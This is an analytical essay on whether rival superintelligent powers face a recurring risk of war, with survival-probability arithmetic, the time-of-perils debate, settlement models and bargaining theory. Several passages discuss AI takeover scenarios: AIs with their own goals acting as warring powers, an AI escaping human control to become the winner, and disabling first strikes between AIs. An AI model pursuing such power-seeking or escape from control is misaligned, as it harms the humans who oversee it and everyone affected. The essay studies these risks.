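# The Risk of Recurring War Among Several Superintelligent Powers

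## The question and its terms

The risk of recurring war among superintelligent powers is the possibility that advanced AI leaves the world with several rivals, none able to rule the rest, that face some chance of a catastrophic war in every century they coexist. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Experts surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that the step just before it, AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks, will arrive by 2047. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that many people now expect this step within a decade.

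Humanity has survived every war between great powers so far, but a rivalry among several superintelligent powers might never stop. The danger of a catastrophic war among them could end, shrink to almost nothing, or recur every century for as long as rival powers exist. If it ends, humanity has one dangerous period to get through. If it recurs, even a small risk in each century makes disaster nearly certain over enough centuries, which lowers both the expected value of the long future and the value of getting safely through the next hundred years.

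### Powers, singletons and decisive leads

A power is any actor able to wage large-scale war or to resist it. The United States is a power, but Luxembourg on its own is not. A multipolar world contains two or more powers, none able to impose its will on the others. The Cold War counts as multipolar in this sense because neither Washington nor Moscow could dictate to the other, though scholars of international relations would call it bipolar. Writers on AI often use the word more loosely. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), describes a multipolar scenario as any situation in which no single agent takes over the world.

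The opposite of a multipolar world is a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. A moral code could also be one if it spread so widely, and its followers enforced it so well, that holdouts found it in their own interest to join. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of it. On Bostrom's account, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

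A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one power to dominate all the others. It is unclear whether anyone has ever had one. In an online discussion of Bostrom's book hosted by Katja Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one reader proposed the early American atomic monopoly as an example, since the United States could have bombed Soviet cities and kept replenishing its stock while its rival was off balance. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity to Germany, and that losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. A frightening new weapon may therefore still fall well short of a decisive lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) draws a similar line for AI. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, which falls short of a decisive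 strategic advantage. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have that advantage, because it would upend the nuclear balance and hold its rivals at its mercy.

Technological maturity is the state in which someone has developed nearly every feasible technology, so that new inventions no longer upset the balance of power. During a technology race, a government has to worry that a rival will find a way to track its missile submarines. At maturity, any sensor that physics allows has already been developed, so whether the submarines can hide is settled. This removes surprise but does not by itself make anyone safe, because the available technologies might favour the attacker.

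### Wars that end and wars that end everything

In 1984 the moral philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills ninety-nine percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. The first would be worse than any tragedy in history, and recovery would take centuries. Parfit held that the second would be many times worse, because it would also destroy every life and achievement that might have followed. The philosopher David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* opens with this comparison, and the distinction appears in most writing on the long-term future.

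Per-period risk is the chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe in a particular century, given survival until then. It excludes the first of Parfit's wars if the survivors rebuild. It includes some disasters that leave many people alive, such as a war whose victor sets up a tyranny that no one can ever overturn. As Bostrom points out, a badly run state today loses ground to its competitors, its people emigrate, and its neighbours may invade or set a better example. A worldwide tyranny would face none of these pressures.

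Recoverable wars still matter to the question because they affect the chance of another war. They leave the survivors in the same rivalry, free to fight again. But they can also frighten the survivors into making better arrangements, as the world wars did when they led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

*High risk, low reward* cites Toby Ord, the author of a book on existential risk, who put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. It also cites a 2008 conference in Oxford, where participants gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by the same date. Both figures cover all causes, so war among superintelligent powers can account for only part of them. They are also informed guesses, with no record of past extinctions to check them against.

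The time of perils hypothesis holds that this risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. In the best-known version, the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets stumbling on world-altering technology. Some limit its use and survive, and others perish. Thorstad argues that the hypothesis lacks good support. Rival superintelligent powers are a difficult case for it, because the dangerous technology would have arrived and humanity would have survived its arrival, but the reason for fighting would remain.

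### States, firms and AI agents

The case closest to present politics is rival states that each control powerful AI, above all the United States and China. These states have territory, populations and nuclear weapons, and humans still make the decisions, or at least can. Rendall and colleagues doubt that human control is secure, because they expect a race to push states towards automating warfare, perhaps including decisions on nuclear launch. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing that it would probably win.

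A rival firm is a power in its own right only if it could resist its government's attempt to close it down. Otherwise, it adds to that government's strength. A firm could plausibly get ahead. Bostrom (2017), writing on openness in AI development, thought a single corporation was more likely to make a critical algorithmic breakthrough than to gain a similar advantage by controlling most of the world's computing power. But it might not keep its lead. In the 2014 discussion of Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought a state was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions.

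The powers could also be AI agents with goals of their own. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies to such agents the bargaining theory that political scientists use for wars between states, though it considers AI with broadly human capabilities, not superintelligence. These powers are harder to count, because copies of one system would fight as a single power if they shared a goal and as separate powers if their goals clashed. The place of humans is also in doubt. Bostrom compares a world of many competing AIs to seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as the strong states and human populations as small principalities that hope for safety by joining the winning coalition. In such a world, humanity might never recover from a war that did only limited damage to the AIs that fought it.

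These cases can blend. A state may believe that it commands its AI and be wrong.

### Whether several powers are safer than one

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein coined the term "polarity problem" for the question of how likely a single dominant superintelligence is if at least one strategic, power-seeking AI comes into existence. Before addressing it, they ask which outcome people should hope for, a point on which people disagree.

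Their tentative answer is that several powers are safer. Suppose that each new AI has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a ten percent chance of a good outcome and no second chance. If a large population of AIs survives, roughly ten percent of them will share humanity's values, which may be enough. Humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do, even if most of the AIs don't care about them. Worries about concentrated human power lead to the same conclusion. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that people discuss the dangers of many AI powers at length and neglect those of one organisation in control. Even Bostrom, who sees large benefits in a singleton, grants that with a bad one "all the eggs are in one basket".

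The opposing argument is that having several powers creates permanent danger. Bostrom imagines that mature biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer an organism that wrecks the natural environment and prohibitively expensive to guard against it. With many independent actors, someone eventually releases it, through accident, blackmail, war or malice, and every additional actor makes this more likely. Even if biotechnology does not turn out this way, cyberwarfare, drones or something nobody has thought of yet might. Having many AIs would not necessarily protect people either. Bostrom observes that competition among many humans did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet. AIs built from the same template might also share the same flaw, which would directly undercut the ten-percent argument because a hundred such AIs would not provide a hundred independent chances.

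I think the central issue is time, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein come close to saying so. They concede that "long-term ineffectual warfare" among AIs could make humanity a civilian casualty, and that a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer if persistent conflict is likely enough.

Their thought experiment describes a population of AIs at one moment and leaves open what happens to it over the following thousand years. Their preference for several powers is therefore justified only if war among those powers is rare or eventually ends.

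On which outcome is likelier, they offer a simple model with three quantities: the time an AI needs to prepare and launch a disabling attack (AT), the time a rival needs to prepare its defence (DT), and the rival's lag behind the leader (LT). They assume that the leader will strike as soon as it can. A single power then results whenever

AT < LT + DT

How fast each AI develops does not affect the result, because development time delays attacker and defender equally. Suppose the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence about 3. With modest spreads around those averages, a single winner is almost certain. If the lag is instead 15 days and an attack takes 30, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that attacks will be quicker than defences and lags longer than attacks. Those conditions favour a single power,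 an outcome they would rather avoid.

The model's inputs are open to dispute, however. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike even by a superintelligence, and other analysts who expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Such countermeasures would lengthen the attack time, and espionage would shorten the lag. The model also stops once both sides have their defences up, so it does not cover whether war would recur after that.

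### Three endings

A world with several superintelligent powers could end with one of them winning, even without a war. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), observe that a country or coalition much more powerful than the rest of the world combined could become the de facto world government. Some people want roughly this outcome. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who would have the United States offer its adversaries a deal once its victory is clear, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who hopes that democracies could turn their lead into a "durable advantage". The winner might also be an AI that has escaped human control, as Rendall and colleagues warn. Trying to win is dangerous even if it fails, because rivals who see a strategic monopoly coming may strike to prevent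 it.

The powers could instead reach a permanent settlement, an arrangement that permanently ends the recurring risk of war. The most discussed version is a treaty monitored or enforced by AI systems designed to follow its terms. A settlement strong enough to end that risk might itself be a singleton under Bostrom's broad definition, but the powers would have built it together and each would keep a share in it. Conquest and settlement may therefore prevent war equally well but lead to very different outcomes for everyone except the conqueror.

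The rivalry could also continue until a catastrophe ends it. This outcome follows, without anyone choosing it, if no power wins, no settlement lasts, and the risk per century does not fade away on its own. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the future with many AIs as "some kind of stable-ish equilibrium". That might be good enough for a few decades, but over thousands of centuries even a slight instability would be fatal. If peace deepened on its own until war became practically impossible, the powers would avoid this outcome, and the peace would amount to a permanent settlement without a formal agreement.

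## How a small recurring chance of war adds up

Suppose the per-period risk is the same in every century. To last n centuries, humanity has to survive the same gamble n times in a row, and its chance of doing so is

(1 − r)^n

where r is the risk per century. At r = 1%, humanity has a 99% chance of getting through the next century and about a 90% chance of getting through the next ten, which may sound tolerable. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is about 37%, and its chance of lasting 1,000 is about 1 in 23,000. A thousand centuries is roughly a third of the time our species has already existed.

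The same calculation for four levels of risk gives these chances of survival:

| Risk per century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 10,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

In each row, the chance of survival falls to a little over a third after 1/r centuries. Cutting the risk by a factor of ten therefore makes the future about ten times longer. That would be an enormous gain on any human timescale, but over a long enough span it only postpones the catastrophe.

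The outcome can be different if the risk keeps falling. If rₙ is the risk in century n, the chance of long-run survival is the product (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…, which for small risks is close to e raised to the power of minus their sum. Humanity therefore has a chance above zero of surviving indefinitely only if the risks fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every century, the sum never exceeds 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

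Even a declining risk may not be low enough to allow indefinite survival. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century, a half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third, and so on. The sum of these risks grows without limit, so the chance of survival approaches zero. But it falls so slowly that it would still be about 87% after a million centuries. In practice, what matters is the total risk over the period one cares about. A risk that falls quickly and then levels off is more worrying. If rival powers can reduce the chance of catastrophe to 0.01% per century but no lower, the bottom row of the table shows their prospects.

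### What the future is worth under constant risk

*High risk, low reward* uses a simple model by Toby Ord to turn these chances into a value for the future. The model assumes that every century humanity survives has the same value, v, that the risk r never changes, and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

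At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. At 1% it is worth 99 such centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose that someone can remove a fraction f of this century's risk, lowering it from r to (1 − f)r, but cannot change the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century brings the century itself, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The action raises the chance of survival by fr, so

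gain = fr × v/r = fv

In this model, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it from 20% to 18% is worth a tenth of a century, and so is cutting it from 1% to 0.9%. When the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove but a shorter expected future to protect, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth only v, the value of one extra century.

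If the rivalry among superintelligent powers continues at the same level of danger, preventing a catastrophe this century leaves humanity facing the same risk in the next. Prevention would still matter a great deal to the people alive at the time, but the case for it would not rest on trillions of future lives.

*High risk, low reward* tests whether other assumptions restore the larger stakes. If the reduction in risk is measured in percentage points, a given reduction is worth less when the risk is high. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk is worth more, but a high risk still limits the gain. For example, if value grows as the square of time, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5v when the risk is 20% and 49,950v when it is 0.2%.

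An action could also lower the risk in every century at once. Its value in the model is

(f/(1 − f)) × (v/r)

At a 20% risk, removing a tenth of the danger from all future centuries is worth just five-ninths of the present century, and removing nine-tenths is worth 45 centuries. As the fraction removed approaches 100%, the value grows without limit. In a footnote, Thorstad grants that ending the risk for all time would have infinite value, but says he knows of no proposed intervention that could do it. A permanent settlement among the powers is a proposal to do this for the part of the risk that comes from war, so the paper's argument leaves open whether such a settlement could work.

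### Why the answer depends on a time of perils

Most people who worry about existential risk do not expect it to stay at its present level forever. To represent their view, Thorstad supposes that the risk is r for N centuries and then drops to a much lower level, which he writes as r_l. Call the value of the safe future V_safe, which is v(1 − r_l)/r_l by the same reasoning as before. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

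fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The part before the plus sign can never exceed v, so any very large value must come from the part after it, which is the added chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by that period's value. That part is large only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. For example, an action might remove a tenth of a present risk of 20%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01%, the action is worth 160 centuries. If the risk drops only to 1%, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the action is worth a tenth of a century at either later level, because humanity will almost certainly not reach the safe period.

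*High risk, low reward* offers an analogy. Someone who faces a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, and has good prospects after it, should spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone who faces that risk every day for a year would do better to enjoy the time left.

The length of the dangerous period matters less when the risk per century is lower. Suppose the risk is now 1% per century and will eventually fall to 0.01%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 9 centuries if the danger lasts ten centuries, and still about 6 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad chose his numbers for people who think the risk from all causes is around 20% per century. Someone who thinks great-power war contributes about 1% per century can be fairly relaxed about how soon the rivalry ends, as long as it does end and the risk afterwards is very low.

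Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall like this. Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its own power, but Thorstad finds this hope short on detail. He considers a more unified humanity, in which governments would weigh everyone's safety, not only that of their own citizens. But the largest countries already contain a sizeable share of the world's population, so he argues that unifying them could make their governments care at most twenty times more about survival, which is far too little to produce the drop in risk that the hypothesis needs. His argument seems right for asteroids or engineered pandemics, where each country bears only part of the harm from neglect. It is less convincing for war, because rival powers that became one would have no one left to fight, however little they cared about the long-term future.

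Thorstad takes more seriously a model that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As a society gets richer, extra consumption matters less to it and it has more to lose, so it shifts resources into safety and the risk falls towards zero. He objects that new technology, more than consumption, drives the risks that worry people most, and that safety technology can itself be dangerous, since a system that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it. The model also assumes that society allocates its resources optimally, but each country would rather leave global safety to others. War makes these objections stronger, because one power's spending on its own safety can threaten its rivals.

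Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, called the hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version, *High risk, low reward*, he says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive. In an online discussion, he explained that he gives no probability for it because he does not think he has provided adequate grounds for one. He also sets aside the argument that AI might end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks, because he thinks it raises too many questions for one paper. His criticisms therefore apply to arguments based on wisdom, wealth and space settlement, and leave the case of superintelligent powers undecided.

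### If the long-run rate is uncertain

All of these formulas require a known risk, but nobody knows the risk. Carl Shulman, who has written on AI and existential risk, raised this point in a 2022 comment on *The discount rate is not zero*. That essay argues that threats will persist and multiply, and estimates that humanity can expect to survive another 8,200 years, roughly what a constant risk of 1.2% per century would give. Shulman's comment draws on the climate economist Martin Weitzman, who showed that over long periods the lowest plausible discount rate dominates the average, because higher rates soon reduce the value of the future to almost nothing.

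Suppose someone thinks the long-run risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century. The expected future is 99 centuries at the higher risk and 9,999 at the lower, for an average of 5,049, and the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about 45%. Nearly all of both figures comes from the low-risk case. Averaging the two rates to 0.505% would instead give an expected future of about 197 centuries and a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000, which is wrong because the world has one risk or the other. The uncertain risk is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.08% per century over 1,000 centuries and 0.017% over 10,000, and it keeps approaching 0.01% as the period gets longer.

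Economists have argued about Weitzman's result. Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the highest discount rate dominate. Most of those involved now accept something like Weitzman's conclusion, though they disagree about the reasons. The puzzle does not really arise for survival, because someone unsure which of two risks is the true one should average the chances of survival by the ordinary rules of probability.

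Shulman thinks humanity has a better than even chance of reaching a state in which the risk is close to zero. *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces his reasons. The ones related to war include local production that lets an economy regrow after a disaster, technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter, and AI police systems that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction. He puts the risk in that state at about one in a million per century, excluding exotic possibilities such as someone shutting down a simulation that we live in. Another reader thought that attacks by misaligned AI could by themselves keep the risk at 1–5%. Shulman replied that a rogue AI would face a society with vastly more AI systems on the side of the law, and would have no room left to grow explosively.

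Weitzman's argument on its own raises the value of the future more than the value of protecting it. In Ord's model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth fv at any constant rate of risk, where v is the value of one century, so uncertainty about the rate leaves the average at fv. Worlds with a tiny constant risk have a vast future but almost no present danger to remove. The gain is large only if we give some credence to a world in which the danger is substantial now and falls later.

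However, even a small chance that the risk will later fall can greatly increase the value of reducing it now. Suppose the risk is 1% this century, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it will then drop to one in a million per century and stay there. Otherwise it remains at 1% forever. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 10v, compared with 0.1v if the drop were impossible. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell makes the same point against Thorstad, arguing that to dismiss the high stakes, one has to show that the time of perils is extremely unlikely, not just that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

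Thorstad answers in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that merely naming a possibility does not entitle anyone to give it a 1% credence. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. That would be very bad, but he would put its probability below 10^−100, which is too low to worry about. In the form that gives the largest values, the time of perils hypothesis requires that the risk is high now, falls by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more without exception. He thinks it is not obvious that this combination of strong claims deserves a credence of 1%, or even 10^−15. He adds that defenders of the long-term future often appeal to a small credence to answer several objections at once, and that each appeal reduces their advantage.

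Yetter-Chappell replied that the carols scenario is nowhere near as credible, and that he had been explaining how expected value works, using illustrative numbers.

Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument, but the claims he lists are not independent. An arrangement robust enough to cut the chance of war by a factor of ten thousand is also likely to last, so the same mechanism could make several of the claims true together. The claim that rival powers will face a 1% risk in every century for a million years is also strong, because it requires a rivalry that never ends, never becomes safe, and never becomes much more dangerous. The disagreement is therefore about whether there is a credible way for the rivalry to end. AI-enforced treaties are the main candidate, and whether to give them a probability of 1%, 50% or almost zero depends on how they would work in detail.

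### Survival as evidence

Multiplying (1 − r) by itself also assumes that r is known and that the centuries are independent. If r is unknown, each century of survival is evidence that it is low.

Suppose that a rivalry among superintelligent powers is equally likely to be volatile, with a 10% risk of war per century, or stable, with a 0.1% risk. The average risk in the first century is 5.05%. A volatile rivalry has only a 35% chance of surviving ten centuries, while a stable one has a 99% chance. Anyone still alive then should think it 74% likely that the rivalry is stable, and should put the next century's risk at about 2.7%. After fifty centuries, the estimate would be about 0.15%. The estimate falls because most volatile rivalries would have ended in destruction by then, leaving almost only stable ones, and not because the powers themselves have changed.

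This is Weitzman's arithmetic from the point of view of someone living through it. In this example, the present century still carries a 5.05% risk, and about half of all worlds fail to reach the fiftieth century. But the arithmetic undermines the claim that a 1% risk now implies a 1% risk in the year 10,000 if humanity survives until then.

*High risk, low reward* contains an answer to this, though Thorstad aims it at the time of perils hypothesis more generally. People who think the present risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will probably be far more powerful. A record of survival shows that humanity could live with the weapons it had, but it is much weaker evidence about weapons that nobody has built yet. This is a good reply during a technology race. For example, the atomic bomb made a thousand years of experience with European wars a poor guide to the next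 one.

The reply is much weaker at technological maturity, because a thousand years of peace among the powers would then be evidence about the weapons they will have in the next thousand. Other things could still change, such as the powers' goals, number and relative strength. Survival would be better evidence than it is today, but it would never prove that the risk is low enough.

### A worked example with settlements that can lapse

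The time of perils model allows for only one change, from danger to lasting safety. But an arrangement among real powers might come late, or fall apart and have to be made again. The following example allows for both possibilities, using numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy.

In any century the world is in a state of rivalry, settlement or irrecoverable catastrophe. Under rivalry, there is a chance each century of c = 1% of catastrophe and s = 10% of a settlement. Under settlement, there is no risk of catastrophe, but there is a chance l = 0.1% per century that the settlement lapses and rivalry returns.

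Starting from rivalry, most centuries bring neither a settlement nor a catastrophe, and the powers carry on as before. When one of the two finally happens, the chance that it is a settlement is

s/(s + c) = 10/11, or about 91%

The remaining 9% is the price of getting there. After that, a settlement lasts for 1,000 centuries on average, and each time one lapses there is again a 1 in 11 chance that catastrophe comes before the next settlement. The world therefore gets through about eleven settlements, or 11,000 centuries, before its luck runs out. More exactly, once the early danger has passed, the long-run risk is about

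c × l/(s + c + l) = 1 in 11,000 per century

which is more than a hundred times lower than the risk under rivalry. The chance of surviving 1,000 centuries, starting from rivalry, is about 83%. Without any possibility of settlement it would be 0.004%.

Changing the chances of settlement and lapse gives quite different worlds:

| Case (c = 1% throughout) | Settlement per century | Lapse per century | Chance settlement comes first | Long-run risk per century | Expected future, in centuries |
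|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No settlement possible | 0 | – | 0 | 1 in 100 | 99 |
| Main example | 10% | 0.1% | 91% | 1 in 11,000 | about 10,100 |
| Slow to settle | 1% | 0.1% | 50% | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1,100 |
| Easily broken | 10% | 1% | 91% | about 1 in 1,200 | about 1,100 |

Making a settlement ten times harder to reach shortens the expected future by about as much as making it ten times easier to break. When settlements are harder to reach, about half of the loss comes from worlds that never settle, and the rest from worlds that settle but fail to do so again after a lapse. The loss from easier breaking comes from each settlement lasting only a tenth as long. Negotiators might therefore face a trade-off between settling quickly and making the settlement last. In this example, a delay is worth accepting if it increases durability by a larger factor than it reduces the chance of settling.

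In Ord's model, reducing risk is worth more when settlements are possible. With the numbers of the main example, removing a tenth of this century's risk of catastrophe is then worth about 10 centuries, a hundred times more than in a rivalry that can never be settled. This is because surviving this century preserves the chance of reaching a settlement later, even if nobody is close to one now.

Even in this example, catastrophe eventually comes as long as l is above zero, because the sum of the risks still grows without limit. The example assumes that a world whose settlement has lapsed is no more dangerous than it was before the settlement, which may be too hopeful if the powers have to rearm in a hurry. Whether 0.1% is close to the right figure depends on what could cause a treaty enforced by AI to lapse, which is a separate question.

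### How often great powers fight

The only record available for estimating a starting value for the risk concerns human states. The standard dataset, the Correlates of War, counts a conflict between states as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) finds 95 such wars between 1823 and 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of 0 to 18 years between starts, and 79% of the wars ended within two years. Battle deaths ranged from the minimum of 1,000 to more than 16.6 million in the Second World War.

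Wars between great powers are much rarer, at about two per century over the last few centuries. None of the most powerful states have fought each other directly since 1945. The starting rate depends heavily on whether this "long peace" reflects a real change or a run of luck. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this in 2018 using a model in which wars keep breaking out at the same rate and their sizes keep coming from the same distribution. He calculated that the quieter pattern would have to hold for another 100 to 140 years before one could rule that model out.

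This shows that wars are so irregular that seventy years of data cannot settle whether the risk has changed. In Nautilus' *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, Clauset added that his test is based only on how often wars happen and how severe they are, and that a model that also included who was fighting, where and why might need fewer years of data.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller was more pessimistic in 2019, seeing no evidence that war has become less likely. Clare (2022), in *How likely is World War III?*, disagrees, pointing out that Braumoeller's own constant-risk model gives only a 21% chance of going this long without a major war. A simple calculation gives about the same figure. At two great-power wars per century, or a 2% chance per year, the chance of 77 years without one is 0.98^77, or 21%. Clare thinks that nuclear deterrence has made such wars more damaging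 and that trade has made peace more profitable, but he finds it hard to side firmly with either view.

The long peace is modest evidence that great-power war has become less likely. If the yearly chance had fallen to a quarter of its old level, 77 years of peace would have been 68% likely, compared with 21% if the chance had stayed constant, so the record favours the lower risk by about three to one. It would favour the hypothesis that such wars had become impossible by less than five to one. That is enough to move someone who was undecided but not someone with a strong prior view, which may explain why informed people still disagree.

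Clare puts the chance of a direct great-power conflict this century at about 45%, and the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at around 10%. In another essay from the same series, he gave about 35% for a "serious, direct conflict" by 2100. The difference gives a fair idea of how uncertain these estimates are. If the old rate of 2% per year still held, the chance of at least one such war by 2100 would be nearly 80%, so he already assumes in both estimates that the world has probably become safer. He has since put the chance of direct conflict before 2050 at 30–40%. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* describes the chance of a new great-power war this century as significant and lists the problem among the most important that humanity will face as it develops advanced AI.

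### Wars that humanity cannot recover from

None of these figures is the r of Ord's model, because humanity can recover from most wars. The per-period risk from war is roughly the chance that a war happens multiplied by the chance that humanity would not recover from it. These two chances can change independently. Nuclear weapons probably lowered the chance of a great-power war while making it far more likely that humanity would not recover from one.

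Clare estimates the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war before 2100 at 1–2%. He broke the danger into chains of events and assigned a probability to each link. In some chains, the war itself causes the disaster, because the powers use nuclear weapons or something worse that they have not yet invented. In others, the war leaves civilisation so weakened that a later disaster destroys it. He put the chance that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter at about 5%, lowering Luisa Rodriguez's estimate of 11% because the underlying climate research is controversial. He left out the possible dangers of great-power tension short of war, such as blocked cooperation or faster weapons development, because he was too uncertain about their overall effect. He also expects further research to change some of the probabilities by a factor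 of ten.

If there is a 45% chance of a great-power war and a 1–2% chance of an irrecoverable one, about one such war in thirty would be irrecoverable. This ratio is the weakest part of the estimate, because no war has ever come close to being irrecoverable. Clare tried another method, based on historical data. He assumed that wars keep breaking out about once every two years and that their death tolls follow a power law, a distribution in which extremely large events are rare but much less rare than under a bell curve. Extending the curve to a war that kills everyone gives a chance of just under 1% this century. But the Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population, so such a war would be about thirty times deadlier than any in the data. *Can a war cause human extinction?* disputes the figure. Scepticism seems justified, since the historical record can't show whether the curve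 holds for wars that large. Killing the last survivors on remote islands, for example, may be much harder than killing the same number of people in cities.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a related point against Thorstad. It argues that only extinction can justify discounting the value of protecting the future as his model does. Thermonuclear war might kill most people, but probably not everyone, and the survivors of a collapsed civilisation might last a very long time. This is a good reason to use a lower r for today's wars, but the argument goes too far if the survivors could never rebuild, since almost everything that might have followed would still be lost.

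Very little of this carries over directly to superintelligent powers, because the data describe human governments, whose armies tire and whose economies run out of money. There may also be many more powers. One reader of *The discount rate is not zero* observed that a Cold War among twenty rivals might need much heavier policing than one between two to be equally safe. Twenty powers form 190 pairs. If each pair independently had a 0.01% chance per century of starting an irrecoverable war, the chance of at least one such war would be about 1.9% per century. Real pairs are not independent, because alliances can prevent some wars and spread others, but the number of rivals still matters.

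The share of wars that are irrecoverable could matter even more, because it affects how many chances survivors get to make a settlement, even when r stays the same. If one great-power war in thirty is irrecoverable, humanity will on average go through about thirty of them. Each would be terrible, but all except the last would leave survivors with a chance to make a settlement. If weapons were so powerful that almost any great-power war was irrecoverable, r could be the same with wars thirty times rarer. But the first war would then probably be the last, so the powers would have to reach a settlement without having seen the kind of war they were trying to prevent.

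## Why rational powers would fight at all

Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that states that reason perfectly, and know that both sides lose by fighting, could still go to war, mainly because they hide things from each other or cannot bind themselves to keep a deal. A superintelligence would be unlikely to make some of the misjudgements that started human wars. If misjudgement were the only cause of war, the per-period risk might fall close to zero once superintelligent powers were in charge, and nobody would need a settlement. But greater intelligence would not obviously stop these powers from hiding things or enable them to bind themselves to a deal.

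### The deal that both sides would prefer

Suppose two powers, A and B, both want a prize worth 100, such as a territory or a share of the world's energy. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and each loses resources worth 10 in the war, whoever wins. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better than war for both. These splits are the bargaining range, and its width of 20 is the sum of the resources the two powers would lose in the war.

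The odds of winning determine where the range lies, but not whether it exists. If A's chance rose to 0.8, the range would run from 70 to 90. A stronger power can get a better deal, but it has no more reason to fight than a weaker one.

Fearon uses this result to challenge several popular explanations of war. One is that a government fights when it expects to gain more than it loses. A expects a net gain of 50 from war, but a peaceful settlement would give it 55. Another is that states fight because no world government stops them. This explains why they are free to fight, but not why they would turn down a better settlement.

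The model assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake. A cautious power prefers a sure 60 to a 60% chance of 100, which widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to war. A reckless power would prefer the gamble, as a compulsive gambler does. Fearon doubts that many leaders have been like this, though he names Hitler as a possible exception.

The argument also assumes that the powers can divide the prize. Only one prince can sit on a throne, and perhaps only one set of values can govern a world order. But powers can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere, and Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that if A and B drew lots for an indivisible prize, with a 60% chance for A, they could expect 60 and 40 instead of the 50 and 30 that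 war offers. But the loser of the draw may refuse to hand over the prize, and the cause of the war is then that nobody can enforce the promise to respect the draw.

### What each side hides

Powers may miss the bargaining range because they do not know where it lies. Suppose B's cost of war is either 10 or 2, and only B knows which. A low cost can mean that B has tougher forces or cares a great deal about the prize. If the cost is 10, B will accept as little as 30, so A can demand 70. If the cost is 2, B expects 38 from fighting and will go to war over any demand above 62.

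A can therefore demand 62 and be sure of peace, or demand 70 and risk war. If q is the probability that B's cost is 10, the larger demand is worth

70q + 50(1 − q) = 50 + 20q

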